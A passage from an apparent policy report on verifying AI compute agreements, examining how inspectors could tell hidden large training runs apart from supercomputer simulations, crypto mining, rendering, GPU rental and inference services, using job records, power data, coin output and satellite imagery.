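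Scientific work is a much less convincing cover for the largest training runs. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole of Frontier for about 200 days, or JUPITER for about 120. Scientists on dozens of other projects would lose their time on the machine, and some would presumably complain. Anyone able to train at that scale probably also has better hardware elsewhere. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) puts the combined capacity of the two largest AI data centres at 2.1 million H100-equivalents, about 90 times that of JUPITER. Supercomputers therefore matter most for rules with thresholds around 10^25 FLOP or lower.

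### Telling a training run from a simulation programme

A verifier with the job logs of a machine like Frontier should be able to see a run of 4.7 million node-hours, but large scientific projects produce similar records.

Supercomputers usually limit a job to 12 or 24 hours, according to *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, 2026). A training run on a quarter of Frontier would therefore appear as a chain of at least 81 day-long jobs, each resuming where the previous one stopped. Each would use about 58,000 node-hours. *Unveiling User Behavior on Summit Login Nodes as a User* (2022) reports that most jobs on Summit, Frontier's predecessor at Oak Ridge, used between 1,000 and 10,000 node-hours.

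Long simulations also run as chains of jobs. The Summit study found more than 1,100 jobs of the same size, about 4,300 node-hours each, for a total of 4.7 million node-hours. That is as many as the hypothetical training run, though on slower nodes. The study also found that 29 users accounted for more than 82% of the node-hours in the data. It is therefore fairly ordinary for a project to take a large share of the machine through hundreds of identical jobs, and the verifier can use job size and duration only to decide which projects to look at. This still narrows the search a lot, since few projects are big enough.

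The number format is more informative. Large models train mostly in 16-bit or shorter formats, while most traditional simulation codes need 64-bit numbers for at least part of their work. If a project declared as fluid dynamics did nearly all its operations in a 16-bit format, that would need explaining. The explanation could be innocent, since some scientists now replace parts of a simulation with a trained model, and others have rewritten their codes to use shorter formats where they can. An ordinary job log does not include the format either, so the operator would have to collect it from counters inside the chips.

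Storage traffic could differ even more. Both kinds of work regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the job's current state from which it can restart after a failure. Graziani and colleagues assume that a checkpoint typically saves about 20% of a node's memory. Each Frontier node has 1,024 GB across its processor and accelerators, so a simulation on a quarter of the machine would save about 490 TB at a time. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP. With about 15 bytes for each parameter and the values needed to continue updating it, the model's checkpoint would be only 1.5 TB. Reading the training text might add 70 TB over the entire run. Frontier's main file system holds 679,000 TB, so neither amount would stand out.

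The size of the checkpoint also affects how often a job should save. Frequent checkpoints waste time on writing, and infrequent ones lose more work when a node fails. When the time to write is short compared with the time between failures, the best interval is approximately

interval = √(2 × time to write × average time between failures)

Graziani and colleagues derive a version of this formula in node-hours, because a job on twice as many nodes fails about twice as often. On the newest machines, the largest jobs fail every few hours on average. A job that fails every five hours should save about every 55 minutes if saving takes five minutes, and about every three minutes if saving takes one second. A simulation would then write in longer, less frequent bursts than a training run.

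This comparison depends on the 20% figure, and some simulations save far less. Users also choose their own checkpoint intervals and often ignore the formula. Frequent small checkpoints are therefore modest evidence of training, and stronger evidence if the project also computes almost entirely in 16-bit formats.

### Recognising jobs by their power draw

Supercomputing researchers used power measurements to identify programs before anyone proposed using them to check AI agreements. Copos and Peisert (2020), in *Catch Me If You Can*, measured the power of a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran scientific benchmark programs. Different programs use the processor and memory in different patterns, which affects their power draw. The method could detect whether a particular program was running, with precision (the share of identifications that are correct) and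 recall (the share of actual runs that the method finds) of up to 95%. Köhler and colleagues (2021) took up the same idea in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*.

Karimi and colleagues (2024) studied a much larger set of jobs, more than 60,000 that ran on Summit in 2021. Their software groups jobs by the shape of their power curves, then either assigns a new job to one of these groups or marks it as unlike anything seen before. This gives a laboratory a useful overview of its own machine, but a job's group does not identify its program, because two unrelated programs can have similar curves.

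These results don't show how well the method would work against a dishonest operator. Kimpson (2026) points out in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* that all three studies assume an operator who is not trying to hide work. Copos and Peisert did consider misuse, but by users who exploit a machine for private gain. In that case, the operator is investigating the misuse and can supply honest measurements and correctly labelled examples. In a dispute over an AI agreement, the operator is the suspect, and the verifier might have to rely on it for both. The 95% figure also comes from known benchmarks on one rack, so it is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate for a whole machine, where hundreds of jobs share the power supply and many of the programs are unfamiliar.

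### Classified and unranked machines

Public records give the least detail about the work that states have most reason to keep secret. El Capitan belongs to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which uses it to maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. Its chips, power draw and speed are public, but the jobs it runs for the weapons programme are not, and publishing them could reveal how the weapons work. Other governments have similar reasons to keep such work secret, whether or not they also train AI models.

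In China, even the existence of a machine may be unconfirmed. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that the country was known to have several machines capable of an exaflop/s but no longer took part in the ranking. TechSpot (2026) says that Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems when relations with the United States worsened. In June 2026, a previously unlisted 42.2 MW machine called LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place. Experts quoted by The Express Tribune (2026) thought that its appearance might reflect China's wish to show that it can make its own chips more than its position in AI. The November list from TOP500 (2026) included no other big Chinese machine. Because submission is voluntary, the ranking can confirm that a machine exists but can't rule out unlisted ones.

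LineShine has no accelerators, but its mixed-precision speed is 7.92 exaflop/s. If training ran at half that speed, the whole machine would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. This estimate is probably optimistic, because nobody has shown that training would run that well on its processors. Even so, a verifier shouldn't clear a machine of this size just because an inventory finds only ordinary processors.

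Missing job records are useful evidence of a hidden training run only where honest operators usually publish them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.5% of operators are hiding a training run and that 90% of those publish no job records. If 80% of honest military computing centres also publish none, the absence of records raises the probability of a hidden run only to 0.56%. At an open university centre, where perhaps 5% of honest operators publish none, the same absence raises it to about 8%.

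Secrecy need not prevent every check, though. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visit sensitive sites under "managed access", which allows the host to cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present. A comparable visit to a classified supercomputer could establish facts such as the number and type of chips, the total energy used, and the node-hours taken by the largest project. Without revealing any weapons code, a trusted counter could report only whether the machine had done more than 10^24 operations in 16-bit formats that year. If it had not, it could not have completed a 10^25 FLOP run in those formats. If it had, the inspectors would need to ask further questions, since weapons laboratories also have legitimate uses for AI.

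The United States already publishes El Capitan's chip type, power and speed, so it evidently does not regard these as secrets worth protecting. A government might refuse to share a count of operations by number format, because that would reveal more, perhaps including how far a weapons laboratory has moved from simulation to AI. Both sides would also have to trust the device that does the counting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes monitoring devices that both sides have vetted and that keep code and data confidential, but predicts that operators will be able to get around them until the technology has improved substantially.

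## Cryptocurrency mines and their conversion to AI hosting

Bitcoin mining can explain a large electricity load but not the presence of AI chips, so an inventory of a mine's chips should settle at once whether mining is the full explanation. An inventory often settles little at the largest supercomputers, because most of them can train AI models.

Electricity is a mine's main running cost, so miners go wherever they can get a lot of it cheaply. In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, describes mines beside hydroelectric dams, a nuclear plant and gas wells. The operators of two mines at a former aluminium smelter in Rockdale, Texas, each expected to need up to 500 MW. A load of hundreds of megawatts at a remote site with few staff is therefore quite normal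 for the industry.

Mining ASICs, however, cannot be used to train AI models, because they cannot do the matrix multiplication that training consists of, and no software update can change that. Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) traces how Bitcoin miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics chips (GPUs), then to reprogrammable chips, and from 2013 to ASICs. Each step increased hashes per joule but made the hardware less flexible.

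### Coins that GPUs can mine

Some cryptocurrencies can still be mined with GPUs, so a site that says it mines one of them could have a legitimate reason to hold GPUs. Ethereum was the most important of these until 15 September 2022, when it dropped proof of work, the guessing race that Bitcoin uses. It now uses proof of stake, in which participants deposit coins for the right to add blocks. Its backers predicted that the change would cut energy use by 99.5%, and the Congressional Research Service says some outside analyses support that figure. After the change, some miners shut down and others moved their GPUs to smaller coins.

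Mining the smaller coins can't use much power for long, because miners won't keep spending more on electricity than they earn. Suppose a coin pays its miners a total of $200,000 a day and electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour. Spending all of that on electricity would buy 4,000 MWh a day, a constant load of 167 MW worldwide. An operator who claims to mine that coin with 100 MW is claiming at least 60% of the network, and the coin's public records would show whether anyone has a share that large.

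Ethereum miners mostly used consumer graphics cards with little networking between them. Data-centre chips on a fast internal network would be an expensive way to mine any cryptocurrency, and their owner could earn far more by renting them out. So the GPU exception has mattered much less since 2022. Mining might still explain a few megawatts of consumer cards, but I would not expect it to explain a 50 MW hall of H100s.

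### What a 100 MW mine should produce

A mine also leaves a record of its output, which few other large computing sites do. A verifier who knows how much energy a mine used can calculate roughly how many coins it should have earned and compare that with the number it received.

A mining machine's speed, called its hash rate, is measured in terahashes (trillions of guesses) per second. The Congressional Research Service gives 255 terahashes per second at 5,304 watts for one 2025 machine, the Antminer S19 XP Hyd, which works out to 20.8 joules per terahash. If cooling and other overhead add 10% to the machines' own draw, a 100 MW site has 90.9 MW left for mining.

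90.9 million watts ÷ 20.8 joules per terahash = 4.37 million terahashes per second

That is 4.37 exahashes per second (EH/s), from about 17,000 machines. With 20% overhead it would be 4.0 EH/s.

The Bitcoin network adds a block about every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and each new block pays 3.125 bitcoin, so all miners together earn 450 bitcoin a day plus transaction fees. If the whole network runs at 1,000 EH/s, the mine's expected share is

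450 × 4.37 ÷ 1,000 = 1.97 bitcoin a day, or about 59 in 30 days

In March 2026, the network's estimated daily hash rate ranged from 840 to 1,600 EH/s. The mine's expected monthly output would be 70 bitcoin at the lowest estimate and 37 at the highest. Much of that range is noise, because analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly blocks arrive, which on any given day depends partly on luck. A verifier can avoid this noise by using the network's difficulty setting, which is public and fixes the average number of hashes needed per block.

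Luck also affects the mine. Working alone, it would find about 19 blocks a month, and a typical month would differ from that by about four. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their work and divides the rewards. The pool measures each member's contribution by counting near misses, guesses that fail the network's target but meet an easier one. Members produce so many near misses that the pool's records are a good measure of each member's hashing, even in a month when the pool was unlucky.

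The age of the machines affects a mine's output more than luck does. The table shows the expected output of the same 100 MW with different machines, assuming 10% overhead and a network hashrate of 1,000 EH/s.

| Energy per terahash | Example | Hash rate | Bitcoin in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 J | Some newer machines | 6.1 EH/s | 82 |
| 20.8 J | Antminer S19 XP Hyd | 4.4 EH/s | 59 |
| 26 J | Whatsminer M50S | 3.5 EH/s | 47 |
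| 98 J | Antminer S9 | 0.9 EH/s | 13 |

If a 100 MW site reports mining 47 bitcoin, it could be running 100 MW of M50S machines, or 80 MW of the more efficient S19s with 20 MW left for something else. Twenty megawatts of H100-class chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks. The verifier therefore needs to know how many of each machine are installed to learn much from the coin count.

The verifier should also use the energy the site actually consumed. EIA assumes, based on what a few operators told it, that mines run at about 80% of capacity. At that rate, a 100 MW mine with S19s would also earn 47 bitcoin with nothing hidden.

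Finally, the records have to cover the specific site in question. A listed mining company usually reports production for all its mines together, and a pool payout doesn't show where the hashing was done. Hourly pool records for the site's own machines would be much better evidence, because their hash rate should fall whenever the site's power draw does.

### How a mine differs from an AI site

Mining and AI buildings differ in several ways, some of which an outsider can see.

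| Feature | Bitcoin mine | Large AI site | Visible from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack density | Shelves of separate machines, 3–5 kW each | Racks of linked chips, from about 40 kW to over 100 kW | No |
| Cooling | Mostly fans and outside air, sometimes liquid | Chillers and liquid loops | Mostly |
| Backup power | Usually none | Batteries and often rows of diesel generators | Generators, yes |
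| Fibre | An ordinary connection is enough | Several high-capacity routes | Only during construction |
| Building | Containers or simple sheds | Sealed, insulated halls | Yes |
| Cost per MW, without the computers | Usually under $1 million | Around $10 million | No, though company accounts may show it |
| Switching off when power is dear | Often, and quickly | Rarely | In hourly power data |

Most of these differences arise because an interruption does more harm to AI training than to mining. A mining machine that loses power loses only the guesses it would have made while it was off, whereas a failure in a training run can stop thousands of chips and force them to restart from the last checkpoint. AI operators pay for batteries, generators and careful cooling to avoid this.

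Mines also have a stronger financial reason than AI hosts to shut down when electricity is expensive. At the bitcoin price on 5 March 2026 ($70,995), the mine in the example earns about $140,000 a day from 2,400 MWh, or $58 per MWh. When electricity costs more than that, the mine saves money by stopping. EIA reports that a Texas programme for large users willing to cut back at peak times had enlisted up to 1,530 MW, with miners as major participants. By contrast, the mining company IREN announced in November 2025 that Microsoft would pay it $9.7 billion over five years for AI computing with a load of 200 MW. At full use, that is about $1,100 per MWh. The price includes the chips, so it isn't all profit, but a company with such a contract would not switch off to save $100 per MWh.

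A load that drops sharply whenever electricity prices spike is therefore good evidence of mining. A flat load is weaker evidence against mining, since a miner with a cheap fixed-price contract may have no reason to stop.

The visible signs also have exceptions. Some mines, including those that use the S19 XP Hyd, cool their machines with liquid and need outdoor cooling equipment that can resemble an AI site's.

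### From mining to AI hosting

The same economics explain why so many miners have moved into AI. In April 2024 Bitcoin's reward per block halved, as it does about every four years, so the same machines earned half as many coins. Meanwhile, AI companies were short of sites with power. The table lists large contracts that six mining companies announced between June 2024 and January 2026. Most of the loads listed cover only the computers, not their cooling.

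| Company | Customer | Announced | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | CoreWeave | June 2024 to February 2025 | 590 MW |
| Galaxy | CoreWeave | March to August 2025 | 526 MW |
| TeraWulf | Fluidstack | August 2025 | 360 MW |
| Cipher | Fluidstack | September 2025 | 168 MW |
| Cipher | Amazon Web Services | November 2025 | 300 MW |
| IREN | Microsoft | November 2025 | 200 MW |
| Riot | AMD | January 2026 | 25 MW |

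CoreWeave and Fluidstack rent AI computing to other companies, so the tenant named on the lease may not be the developer training a model on the chips. (The section on contracts and accounts covers customers as evidence.) The contracts total nearly 2,200 MW, enough for around two million H100-class chips. This is the capacity the companies agreed to deliver, and construction can take a year or more after the announcement.

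AI customers mainly want a mine for its grid connection. By December 2025 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was tracking about 226 GW of requests to connect large loads, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 73% of this was for data centres and 9%, or 20 GW, for mines. A site that already has a substation and permission to draw several hundred megawatts can avoid much of the wait for a connection. Galaxy's Helios campus in West Texas, for example, was a Bitcoin mine with room on the grid for expansion when Galaxy bought it in 2022.

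A conversion usually keeps the mine's land, substation and high-voltage equipment. The operator removes the ASICs and either guts the building or puts up a new one, then adds liquid cooling, backup power, fibre and the fast network that links the chips. TeraWulf told investors to expect costs of $8–10 million per megawatt for its Fluidstack buildings, which suggests that little of a mine beyond its power supply is useful for AI hosting.

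Construction on that scale is easy to see from above, but not every conversion needs it. In 2025 IREN began replacing ASICs with air-cooled GPUs at its existing site in Prince George, British Columbia. A verifier who relied on seeing new chillers and cranes could miss this kind of conversion. The site's total load might hardly change either, because the GPUs use power that the ASICs had been using.

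### What heat shows at Rockdale

In December 2025 the British company SatVu released a thermal satellite image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale. The image has a resolution of 3.5 metres, enough to distinguish individual buildings and large pieces of equipment. SatVu (2025) says heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

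Thermal images can help check a declared load. If an operator says that half of its halls are empty but all of them are warm, the discrepancy needs an explanation. Repeated images could also show whether a new building has started operating, or whether a declared mine shuts down when power is expensive.

A site's heat reveals no more about which chips used the power than its electricity bill does. The type of cooling equipment offers a hint, with the exceptions already mentioned, but the equipment would also be visible in an ordinary photograph.

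The image is also older than its release date suggests. According to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, it most likely dates from 2023, because the satellite that took it failed in December of that year. SatVu did not name the mine, though Riot's 700 MW facility is in Rockdale. If the image does show Riot's site, it was taken at least two years before the AMD lease, so it can't show which halls now hold AI chips.

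### Who keeps count of the mines

EIA's February 2024 count is still the best public list of American mines, but it has large gaps. EIA found 137 sites by searching company reports, trade publications, news articles and miners' replies to members of Congress. It could establish the maximum power of only 101 of them, and the often-quoted total of 10,275 MW covers only those 101. It had both a location and a capacity for 52. EIA also warns that miners can move their machines in containers to wherever power is cheaper, so such a list goes out of date quickly.

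To get better figures, EIA obtained emergency approval in January 2024 for a mandatory monthly survey of miners, which Fortune (2024) says covered 82 companies. Riot and an industry group called the Texas Blockchain Council sued on 22 February, arguing that there was no emergency and that the questions would expose proprietary information. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas Blockchain Council v. Department of Energy*, a federal judge blocked the survey on 23 February, finding that the government's case for an emergency fell "far short". On 1 March EIA agreed to destroy the data it had received. Utility Dive reported that EIA planned to try again later that year through the normal procedure, but by April 2026 it had not.

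The dispute was about procedure, and the court never ruled that the government may not ask miners about their electricity. EIA has since turned to data centres in general, starting with voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026. On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of every US data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and would publish only aggregate figures. The notice does not settle whether answering would be mandatory. For the pilots, EIA (2026) defined a data centre as a building, or part of one, that mainly houses servers and related equipment, so a field of mining containers might not count.

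Congress may have gone further by passing a bill requiring EIA to include computing sites in one of its regular electricity surveys. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal site JD Supra, says the bill passed on 1 December.

Texas already has a register of large cryptocurrency mines. The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order Adopting New 16 TAC §25.114* requires mines on the main Texas grid to register if the facility's total load exceeds 75 MW and its operator can choose to interrupt at least 10% of that load. They must report their owners, location, peak load, annual consumption, and whether the installation is fixed or movable. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the penalty for failing to register is up to $25,000 per violation per day.

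The register was designed to protect the grid, and operators don't have to report their chips in it. One company asked the commission to set up a process for determining how much of a site's load is mining, and to exempt sites where mining accounts for less than half. The commission declined both requests, so a registered mine could use most of its power for something other than mining. If a mine changes to another use, its operator can let the registration lapse. Commission staff send ERCOT a list of lapsed registrations each year, which would be a good place for a verifier to look for conversions, but the public can't see the register.

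ERCOT has also surveyed more than 400 data-centre projects about their energy and water use. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% answered, but by 3 December only six had said they were open to making their answers public. So a state regulator may know a good deal about a site that a foreign verifier knows almost nothing about.

### Half-converted sites

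A site that is part mine and part AI data centre is harder to check than a site that is only one or the other, because the operator can show real ASICs, pool payouts and a valid registration, but this evidence explains only part of the load.

If a 100 MW mine converts 30 MW to AI hosting, the meter at its grid connection still reads about 100 MW. Its coin output should fall by 30%, but the operator switching off more often or keeping its older machines could also explain the drop. A thermal image shows only that every hall is active. If the operator has declared some AI hosting, finding AI chips no longer contradicts the declared use, and the question becomes how much AI hosting the site does.

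Price spikes can help distinguish mining from AI hosting, because the mining load should drop when electricity becomes very expensive, while the AI load keeps running. If a site's load used to fall almost to zero during price spikes and now never falls below 30 MW, about 30 MW has probably become something other than ordinary mining. Hourly readings are enough for this test. However, it depends on the operator choosing to switch the mine off, and some of the remaining load may be cooling or machines on a different power contract.

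At very large sites, even a careful reconciliation can miss a substantial AI load. At a 700 MW site, a 5% error in expected coin output corresponds to 35 MW, more than Riot's entire initial lease to AMD. That much power could run enough H100-class chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in just over eight days.

Separate meters for the mining halls and the AI halls would remove most of this difficulty. The verifier could compare the mining halls' energy use with their pool records and inspect the halls to confirm they contain only ASICs. In the AI halls, the verifier could count the chips to determine how much computing they could do, but would still have to find out whether the customer was training a model or running one.

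## GPU rental, rendering farms and inference services

An inspector can expose a false cryptocurrency mine by looking at its chips. This works less well for rendering farms, GPU rental companies and inference services, which can all have legitimate reasons to own hardware that can train a model. Rendering is the easiest of these uses to check, because real farms are small and usually use a different type of chip. Rental is harder, because the company may not know what its customers are doing. Inference is the hardest, because a legitimate service can have the same chips, buildings and power draw as a training site.

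### Rendering farms

Film studios have run some of the best-documented farms. Weta Digital, a visual-effects company in New Zealand, rendered *Avatar* (2009) on roughly 40,000 processor cores. Disney used about 55,000 cores at four sites for *Big Hero 6* (2014). If each core accounted for 10 to 20 watts, including memory and cooling, Disney's farm drew 0.55 to 1.1 MW. Farms have probably grown since then, and many now use graphics chips, but their owners publish few figures.

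The amount of work available also limits the size of a rendering farm. A 100-minute film at 24 frames a second has 144,000 frames. If the studio renders every frame ten times as it makes changes, and each attempt takes 200 core-hours, the film needs 288 million core-hours.

144,000 × 10 × 200 = 288 million core-hours

At 10 watts per core, rendering the film takes about 2.9 gigawatt-hours, which a 10 MW farm would use in 12 days. That farm would need about 30 such films a year to stay busy, and a 100 MW farm would need about 300. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Even so, rendering is a normal explanation for a 1 MW load. At 10 MW, the operator should be able to name several major customers. At 50 MW or more, rendering is implausible without extraordinary evidence.

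Distributed render networks send frames to graphics cards that belong to many separate owners. A network of 10,000 cards at 500 watts each would draw 5 MW in total, but most owners would each draw only a few kilowatts. Such a network can't explain a large load at one address unless most of its cards are there.

The type of chip provides a second check. Farms that render on GPUs mostly use graphics cards, which have circuits for tracing rays of light. The H100 has no such circuits, so a hall full of H100s would be an unusual and expensive choice for rendering. Graphics cards also have much slower links to each other than H100s do. Nvidia's RTX 5090 exchanges data with other cards through the motherboard, at about a seventh of the speed of the direct links between H100s. The slower links hardly matter for rendering, because each card can work on its own frame as long as the scene fits in its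 memory.

Slow links between graphics cards greatly hinder the training of large models. The 1.5 TB checkpoint of the 100-billion-parameter model in the Frontier example would fill at least 47 RTX 5090s, which have 32 GB of memory each, and those cards would have to exchange data constantly during training. The RTX 5090 has less memory than the H100, which has 80 GB, but some professional graphics cards have more, so link speed is better evidence than memory. A farm of graphics cards could still train smaller models or run finished ones.

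Readings from a chip's built-in sensors could also help distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy at this task, but only 36 of its 1,404 test runs involved rendering or video.

### What a rental company knows about its tenants

A company that says it rents out GPUs may be telling the truth as far as it knows, but a tenant may falsely declare that it is running simulations when it is training a model. A verifier therefore needs a declaration from each large tenant as well as from the company that owns the chips. If a tenant rents the chips to another customer, the verifier also needs a declaration from that customer.

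Even a company that runs computers for its own staff may depend on the staff to report what they use them for. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba. The fleet's records list each job as training or inference, based on what users report.

A rental company can still learn a lot without reading its customers' data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what cloud providers can record about each job.

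| Information | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and how long the tenant uses them | Yes, to reserve the machines |
| Traffic between machines, data entering and leaving, energy use | Yes, to monitor the equipment |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do |
| The tenant's code, data and training settings | No, because this would violate the tenant's privacy |

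A provider may see less when a tenant rents whole machines and installs all the software on them. The provider might then have only readings from the network ports and the power supply.

Seferis and Fist suggest that providers ask tenants to declare the purpose of each job. If a tenant declares training, the provider accepts this. Otherwise, the provider checks the job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines against set limits. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds one or two counts as "potentially training" and gets a closer look.

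For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP on total computation. They calculate the total from the hardware's theoretical speed, at which 1,000 H100s would pass the limit in about 12 days. Nearly every large tenant would therefore count as at least potentially training a model, whatever it was doing. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect that few companies can afford the largest runs. A verifier can use their method to choose which tenants to question, but these would often include honest tenants running a large simulation or a popular chatbot.

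Rental records can also test the company's honesty. Suppose a site has 20,000 H100-class chips, and its invoices show that tenants rented an average of 14,000 over a month. The other 6,000 should have been idle, drawing much less power than busy chips. If the site's meter shows nearly full load all month, someone is using the unrented chips. Those 6,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 48 days.

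### How much of the world's AI computing is inference

Neither the chips nor the size of the load distinguishes inference from training, so the verifier might at least want to know how common honest inference is.

Estimates of how AI computing is split between training and inference vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that training recently took nearly 70% of AI data-centre capacity and predicts that inference will take the larger share in the next five to ten years. The 70% figure is second-hand, and its reliability is unclear. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) cites older estimates that inference accounts for 35% to 60% of AI's energy use, and a projection that it will make up 85% of the AI computing load by 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an argument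 that developers get the most from their chips by dividing them about evenly between training and inference, though companies may not do so.

The Alibaba records are more direct evidence. Live inference, which answers users as they wait, made up 54.6% of the workload. Offline inference, which runs in batches, made up 21.6%, and training made up 19.5%. However, these figures leave out the initial training of Alibaba's largest models, which typically happens on separate clusters. About 70% of the live-inference GPU time went to older kinds of AI, such as product recommendation systems.

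Inference is common enough to be a believable declared use. But a company-wide split between training and inference is weak evidence about any one site, because a company can put most of its training at a few sites.

### Why a daily rhythm in requests may not appear in the power

Requests to a live service follow its users' day. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to Alibaba's cloud service over four months and found that demand peaked in the afternoon and fell steeply in the early morning. In a one-day record in *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (2026), the request rate more than tripled between the quietest and busiest periods. The pattern is regular enough that *WarmServe* (2025) used past demand to predict the peaks of several services with an average accuracy of 92.7%.

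The size of the peaks is less regular. At a Microsoft coding service, the highest peak in one week was 35% above the lowest weekday peak, according to *Hierarchical Prediction-based Management for LMaaS Systems* (2025). On smaller services, individual models may have no daily traffic pattern. *Prism* (2025) found that a model's traffic at a given hour was almost no help in predicting its traffic at the same hour the next day. The lack of a daily pattern is therefore weak evidence that a load is not a small service.

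In the Alibaba fleet, the chips that ran live inference were busier by day, while the training chips were equally busy around the clock. This difference may be hard to see in hourly electricity data, because power changes much less than the number of requests. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) used the fleet's job records to estimate that it drew 55.8 MW on average, and that the difference between the highest and lowest hours of a day was only about 6% of that. These figures are for a mixed fleet in 17 clusters, and nobody metered its power. The estimate also assumes that a chip assigned to live inference always draws at least 43% of its rated power, which reduces the estimated daily variation.

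Measurements on single chips help explain the flatness. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) reports that an A100 serving a model with 32 billion parameters drew about 350 watts when it handled one request at a time and about 400 when it could handle up to 256 at once. The difference is small because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new token, and one read can serve many users.

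A chip with no requests uses less power. In tests described in *From Servers to Sites* (2026), the power of a lightly used H100 rose when a request arrived and fell when it finished. Whether a site's load dips at night therefore depends largely on how many chips the operator leaves idle. Idle chips are expensive, and *Valve* (2026) describes clusters with 8,045 GPUs that run batch work whenever live requests leave a chip free. This recovered as much computing as 2,170 extra GPUs would have provided.

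An honest inference service can thus have a flat load. A deep dip every night would be better evidence of inference, because a developer would have little reason to stop a training run when its users go to bed. The size of the peaks may also help. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that training leaves only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because the chips all peak together, while inference leaves about 21%. Batch work could use some of that spare power, however.

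Live users also expect quick answers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to one inference platform. Response times ranged from less than a second to tens of seconds and depended mostly on the length of the answer. If a site serving such users paused for an hour, people would notice unless other sites took over. If its power draw drops for an hour while the public service continues normally, the verifier can ask where the requests went.

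### When inference is part of training

Developers use inference to make new models as well as to serve customers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can use most of the chips.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run by the AI company Reflection that used about 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million attempts. For every chip that updated the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran inference, so roughly 80% to 84% of the chips in this training run were doing inference.

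Inference and training can also share a chip or take place far apart. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which every GPU alternates between the two. In the system *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes, separate inference machines produce the attempts and send them to the training machines as files. The inference machines can join or leave during the run. If a site hosts only these inference machines, its operator could truthfully say that all its chips run inference, even though all their output is used to train a new model.

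Developers also use finished models to write synthetic data, meaning text or solutions for training another model. Alibaba's offline inference category includes this work and model testing. Some of the 21.6% is therefore model development, but the published categories don't show how much.

Operators switch chips between these activities as demand changes. At Alibaba, departments can release chips they don't currently need, and low-priority jobs use them until the department needs them back. Li and colleagues report that this scheme raised the share of GPUs assigned to jobs from 68% to 93%. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2025 that it reduces its inference service at night and uses the freed chips for research and training. An inspection of such a site on a weekday afternoon could find the inference work its operator had declared and miss the training done at night.

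A rule that limits training therefore has to define which activities count as training. Counting only parameter updates would leave out about four-fifths of the chips in Reflection's run, while counting all inference would include every answer a chatbot gives a customer. A narrower option is to count inference only when its output is used to train a model, which would cover both reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

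To apply that option, the verifier needs more detailed records than "training" and "inference". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report computing separately for several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference would still need dividing, because it includes both employees' coding assistants and models that generate training data. To separate these uses, the operator would have to record where the output went.

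### Checking a 50 MW service against its users

A verifier can also check whether an inference service has enough users to explain the electricity it uses. For example, an operator might claim that a 50 MW site runs a chatbot on H100s.

The first step is to estimate the number of chips. Newkirk and colleagues found that a server with eight H100s, rated at 10.2 kW, drew on average no more than 76% of that even in demanding training. That is at most about 7.8 kW per server, or 0.97 kW per chip. Adding 20% for cooling and other equipment gives about 1.16 kW per chip.

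50,000 kW ÷ 1.16 kW = about 43,000 chips

The number of tokens each chip produces depends on the model, the length of the prompts and how many requests the chip handles at once. An assumed range of 100 to 1,000 output tokens per second gives

43,000 × 100 × 86,400 seconds = 370 billion tokens a day

43,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 seconds = 3.7 trillion tokens a day

The top of this range is realistic for an efficient service. DeepSeek reported generating 168 billion output tokens in one day in February 2025 on an average of about 1,800 H800s (a version of the H100 made for China), or nearly 1,100 tokens per second per chip.

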